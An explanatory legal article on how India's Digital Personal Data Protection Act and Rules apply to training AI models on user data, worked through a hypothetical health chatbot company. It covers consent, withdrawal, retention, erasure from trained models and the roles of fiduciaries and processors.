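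A company seeking users' consent must first send them a notice. Under rule 3 of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's final Rules, users must be able to understand the notice without reading anything else, so a paragraph deep in the terms of service isn't enough. The notice must list the personal data item by item, state the purpose, and describe the services or uses the processing will enable. It must also link to a place where users can withdraw consent, exercise their rights and complain to the Board. IAPP's *Dawn of India's new privacy era* notes that the final Rules add a duty to state purposes clearly, which the draft lacked.

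A consent notice that says "We use your data to improve our services" would probably be too vague. A company would be safer telling users that it wants to use the text of their chats from the past year to fine-tune the model that answers health questions. Users must be able to read the notice in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the Constitution, and Ikigai Law took this to mean that companies must prepare a version in each language.

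Section 6 requires consent to be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, with a clear affirmative action. Silence is not consent, and a pre-ticked box probably isn't either. Because consent must be unconditional, it is also risky to lock out users who refuse to let a company train on their data, since the chatbot can answer their questions without that training. However, the Act doesn't expressly forbid locking them out.

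Consent covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose, even if the user agrees to more. The official text in the Gazette of India gives the example of a telemedicine app whose user agrees to share her phone's contact list. The app doesn't need the list to provide telemedicine, so her consent doesn't cover the list. Similarly, a chatbot user who agrees to training on her chats and phone number has probably consented only to training on the chats.

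The necessary parts of a chat are harder to identify. A user's age may help the model learn which symptoms are serious, and her home town might help a little too. Almost any extra detail can improve a model slightly, so if "necessary" meant "useful", the limit would exclude very little. The company could defend its use of the data more easily if it removed details that barely affect the model's answers.

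Of the 10,000 users, 7,000 agree to the new notice and 3,000 refuse or ignore it. The company may train on the chats of the 7,000. It can keep answering the other 3,000 but must not train on their chats. The Observer Research Foundation, a think tank, warns that case-by-case consent significantly reduces the data available for training, and here the company loses the chats of 30% of its users. The loss may also be uneven. If people with HIV or depression refuse more often than people with colds, the model will learn less about illnesses that people find hard to discuss.

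The company might hope to anonymise the 3,000 users' chats and then use them, because the Act does not cover data that no longer relates to an identifiable person. Deleting names is not enough if a chat still mentions a rare disease and a small village, which together could identify the user. Anonymising is itself an operation on personal data, so the company arguably needs a legal ground for that step too.

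Section 5(2) lets a company keep processing data under consent given before May 2027 until the user withdraws it, provided the company sends a notice as soon as reasonably practicable. This won't help the chatbot company if its users agreed to the use of their data only for answering their questions. The section also doesn't specify whether an old consent must meet the new standard, so it's uncertain whether a box ticked years ago beneath forty pages of terms is still valid consent.

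### Data that users volunteer

The company might argue that it can skip the notice because users volunteered their chats. Section 7(a) allows processing without consent for the "specified purpose" for which a person voluntarily provided her data, as long as she has not indicated that she objects. In one of the Act's illustrations, a pharmacy customer asks for a receipt by text message, and the pharmacy may use her details to send it. In another, someone asks an estate agent for help finding a flat, and the agent must stop processing her data once she says she no longer needs help.

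Both illustrations tie the permission to what the person asked for. A user who types "Is this rash serious?" wants an answer about the rash. Training a later model on her question mainly serves the company and its future users, so section 7(a) does not clearly cover it.

Economic Laws Practice's *'Voluntarily' provided personal data* (2026) gives another reason to read section 7(a) narrowly. People start most online transactions themselves, so a broad reading would let companies avoid the consent rules almost everywhere. The law firm would limit the section to cases where the person clearly initiates the disclosure for a specific, reasonably expected purpose. Data collected through mandatory sign-up fields would not qualify, and using volunteered data for any other purpose would need notice and consent. The firm accepts that the line between volunteered and solicited data is still unsettled.

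The company could best defend training on users' questions by telling them about it above the chat window. Anyone who then types a question has arguably volunteered it for training as well as for getting an answer. But a user who needs medical advice may have no real choice about the training, and the company would be using a warning to get around the requirement that users consent through a clear affirmative action.

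The Act defines "specified purpose" as the purpose mentioned in the company's notice, yet lawyers generally read section 7(a) as requiring no notice. Koppikar (2025), in *Data rules*, asks when legitimate use could apply if companies must specify and notify every use. A court could avoid the problem by taking the purpose from the person's request, as the Act's illustrations do. That would let the pharmacy send its receipt but wouldn't help the chatbot company.

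Other legitimate uses are no better for this project. The medical emergency ground might let the company process a chat about chest pain to get the user help, but not to train a later model. Employers may process data for employment purposes, which Kazia and Kittane think allows many uses of AI in managing staff, but training a commercial health product on employees' chats would be hard to defend as an employment purpose.

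Companies that later decide to train AI on data they already hold face the same problem. In Bar and Bench's *India's AI companies have a data privacy problem*, the lawyer Faraz M Siddiqui describes a money-tracking app that collects data on people's purchases for years, then uses it to train a credit-scoring or fraud-detection system. He doubts that consent at sign-up would cover this. King Stubb & Kasiva also warn against assuming that consent for one purpose extends to unrelated AI training.

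### When users withdraw

Suppose the chatbot company fine-tunes its model on the 7,000 users' chats on 1 September 2027, and 500 of those users withdraw their consent to training on 1 October. Withdrawing consent must be about as easy as giving it, so if users agreed with one tap, the company shouldn't make them write a letter.

The September training remains lawful because, under section 6(5), withdrawing consent does not affect the legality of earlier processing. The company must stop training on the 500 users' chats, and make its contractors stop too, within a "reasonable time", which the Act does not define. A second training run in January 2028 may use only the other 6,500 users' chats. The 500 withdrew consent only for training, so the company can still keep their chat histories for as long as it needs them to provide the service.

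Section 8(7) requires the company to erase data when a user withdraws consent, unless another legal duty requires it to keep the data. Rule 8(3) creates such a duty by requiring retention for at least one year. The company must therefore keep the personal data and logs from the September training run until at least 1 September 2028 and then erase them, unless another law requires it to keep them longer. An illustration in the Rules applies the one-year minimum even to a customer who deletes her account.

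The company can't use this material for training in the meantime, because training is not among the permitted purposes. Economic Laws Practice's *Shaping India's Data Protection Regime* (2025) notes that the government can use the retained data for national security and to help decide whether to designate a company for extra duties. The sensible course is to delete the 500 users' chats from the training set in October and keep one copy in a locked archive. Under the draft, the company might have erased much more in October, because the one-year period applied only to logs and data needed to investigate unauthorised access, as Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* points out.

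The year in the retention rule runs from the date of processing. The Act counts storage as processing, so on a literal reading each day of storage would start another year. But the illustration counts from the date of a purchase, which suggests that the year runs from the last actual use.

A user who only asks for erasure may get less than one who withdraws consent to training. Under section 12, the company can refuse to erase data it still needs for the specified purpose, and it could say it needs her chats for the next training run. That argument fails once she withdraws consent.

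Even if nobody withdraws consent, the company must erase the training data once it is reasonable to assume that the data no longer serves its purpose. Ikigai Law notes that the Rules set a three-year inactivity limit for very large shopping, gaming and social media platforms. A chatbot with 10,000 users has no fixed limit. If the company's notice mentioned only one new version of the model, the purpose probably ends when that version is finished. A notice about "future models" would let the company keep the data longer but might not be specific enough to make the consent valid.

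### Does erasure reach the trained model?

After October, the 500 users' chats may still influence the model's answers. Neither the Act nor the Rules mention trained models, so it is unclear whether the company has to do anything about this.

The industry view is that deleting the stored data is enough. Two days after the Rules came out, Kawale and Aryan (2025) reported in *Training AI models using data may need a rethink* that industry experts said companies could delete the data behind an existing model without affecting its efficiency. Retraining the model might involve significant cost and effort. Ashok Hariharan, chief executive of the identity-verification company IDfy, saw the stored training data as a bigger problem than the models. In his view, companies must delete user data from training repositories on time even if the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts,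 stay the same. He warned that such data often survives in systems that save earlier versions of files.

Hariharan's warning is useful because a company could easily delete the current dataset and forget last month's copy. But deleting the data doesn't alter a model already trained on it, so anything the model memorised is still there. The model working just as well after the deletion therefore doesn't show that the personal data has gone. Deleting a former user's stored chats hasn't protected her if the chatbot still replies with her diagnosis when someone enters her name.

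Whether the law requires more depends on whether the weights contain personal data. The Act defines data broadly, as a representation of information suitable for communication, interpretation or processing by people or machines. A model that can reproduce a named user's diagnosis therefore seems to contain personal data, even though nobody could identify which weights store it. A model that has learned only that certain rashes often itch probably does not, because that fact isn't about any particular person.

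Section 6(5) gives developers a limited defence. Under it, the September training stays lawful, but the section doesn't necessarily protect what the company keeps after October. The company must erase the chats, for example, even though it collected them lawfully.

Cost is a better practical argument, though section 8(7) has no exception for expensive erasure. If the 500 users had withdrawn on 500 different days, retraining after each withdrawal would be absurd. Instead, each time the chatbot company makes a new version, it could leave out everyone who has withdrawn by then. It only fine-tuned an existing model, so it can fine-tune the original again on the remaining 6,500 users' chats. A developer whose users' data went into a large model's original training would pay far more to retrain.

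If every trained model counted as personal data, rule 8(3) might also require the company to keep the old model for a year before erasing it, which would be odd. A test based on what the model can reveal makes more sense. The company would try to extract the 500 users' details, and would retrain or withdraw the model if it succeeded. If it found nothing after careful testing, it would only need to delete the stored chats. The Act's definitions support this approach, but no Indian authority is known to have adopted it. The company's failure to extract a detail also doesn't prove that nobody else can.

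Correction raises the same problem. If a user tells the company that it recorded the wrong diagnosis, section 12 requires the company to correct her data. Changing the stored record is easy, but the model may keep repeating the error.

### When one company supplies the model and another the data

Many chatbot companies don't build their own models. Suppose this one sends its users' chats to a model company, which fine-tunes a private version of its model that only the chatbot company can use. The chatbot company decides why and how to use the chats, so it is the data fiduciary, and the model company is its processor. The two companies need a valid contract. When the 500 users withdraw consent, the chatbot company must make the model company stop using their chats and, after the retention period, erase them.

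Section 8(1) makes the chatbot company responsible for its processor "irrespective of any agreement to the contrary", so the contract can't transfer that responsibility. Siddiqui warns AI companies that a clause blaming the supplier will not protect them under the Act. Such a clause might still help the company recover its losses from the supplier.

If the model company also keeps the chats to improve the model it sells to everyone, it becomes a fiduciary for that use, like the start-up that keeps a hospital's cough recordings. It then needs its own legal ground. The 7,000 users' consent to improving the chatbot doesn't cover improving a general model unless the notice said so. If the two companies plan the training together, both may be fiduciaries, because the Act's definition includes anyone who decides the purpose and means of processing "in conjunction with other persons". The Act doesn't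 explain how they should divide the work of answering users.

If a model company only supplies a finished model, and the chatbot company runs and fine-tunes it on its own computers, the model company never handles the chats. It is neither a fiduciary nor a processor for them, though it may be a fiduciary for the personal data it used to build the model.

Users may not know which of these arrangements applies. Section 11 lets them request a summary of their data, and the names of the fiduciaries and processors that received it, from the company they gave consent to. However, they have rights of access and erasure only against a fiduciary that has their consent or to which they voluntarily gave their data under section 7(a). If the model company obtained the chats any other way, a user might have to complain to the Board to get them erased.

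### The Handbook's advice and its tuberculosis case study

The Handbook covers most of these steps. In GIZ's contents list, notice and consent take up seven pages, legitimate uses two and individuals' rights four, and fiduciary and processor roles have a separate chapter. According to Ikigai Law's launch note, the Handbook advises developers on how to choose between consent and a legitimate use, and how to apply the rules to mixed datasets and to models that keep learning after release. It also sets out strategies for anonymising data, pseudonymising it (replacing names with codes) and collecting less of it.

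The note says that teams building AI for health care often accept slightly lower accuracy to protect privacy and reduce their regulatory risk. It gives no figures and doesn't name the teams. The same approach is sensible for the chatbot company, which could drop home towns from its training data if the answers barely got worse.

The Handbook's first case study is Cough Against TB, a tool from the Indian non-profit Wadhwani AI that screens people for tuberculosis by the sound of their coughs. The Act would treat screening a patient and training the tool as separate purposes. A clinic might be able to screen without consent under section 7(g), which covers health services during an outbreak or other threat to public health. Using a patient's recording to train a later version has much less to do with providing that patient a service, so the developer would be safer asking for consent.

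To learn which coughs indicate tuberculosis, a model needs each recording matched with a test result, but it doesn't need the patient's name. The clinic can replace the name with a code and keep the list that connects codes to patients. The recordings remain personal data while that list exists, because the clinic can still identify each patient. Destroying the list protects patients better, but then the developer can't find and remove the recording of someone who withdraws. The developer would also have to make sure the recordings were anonymous, since a microphone might have picked up a nurse calling a patient by name.
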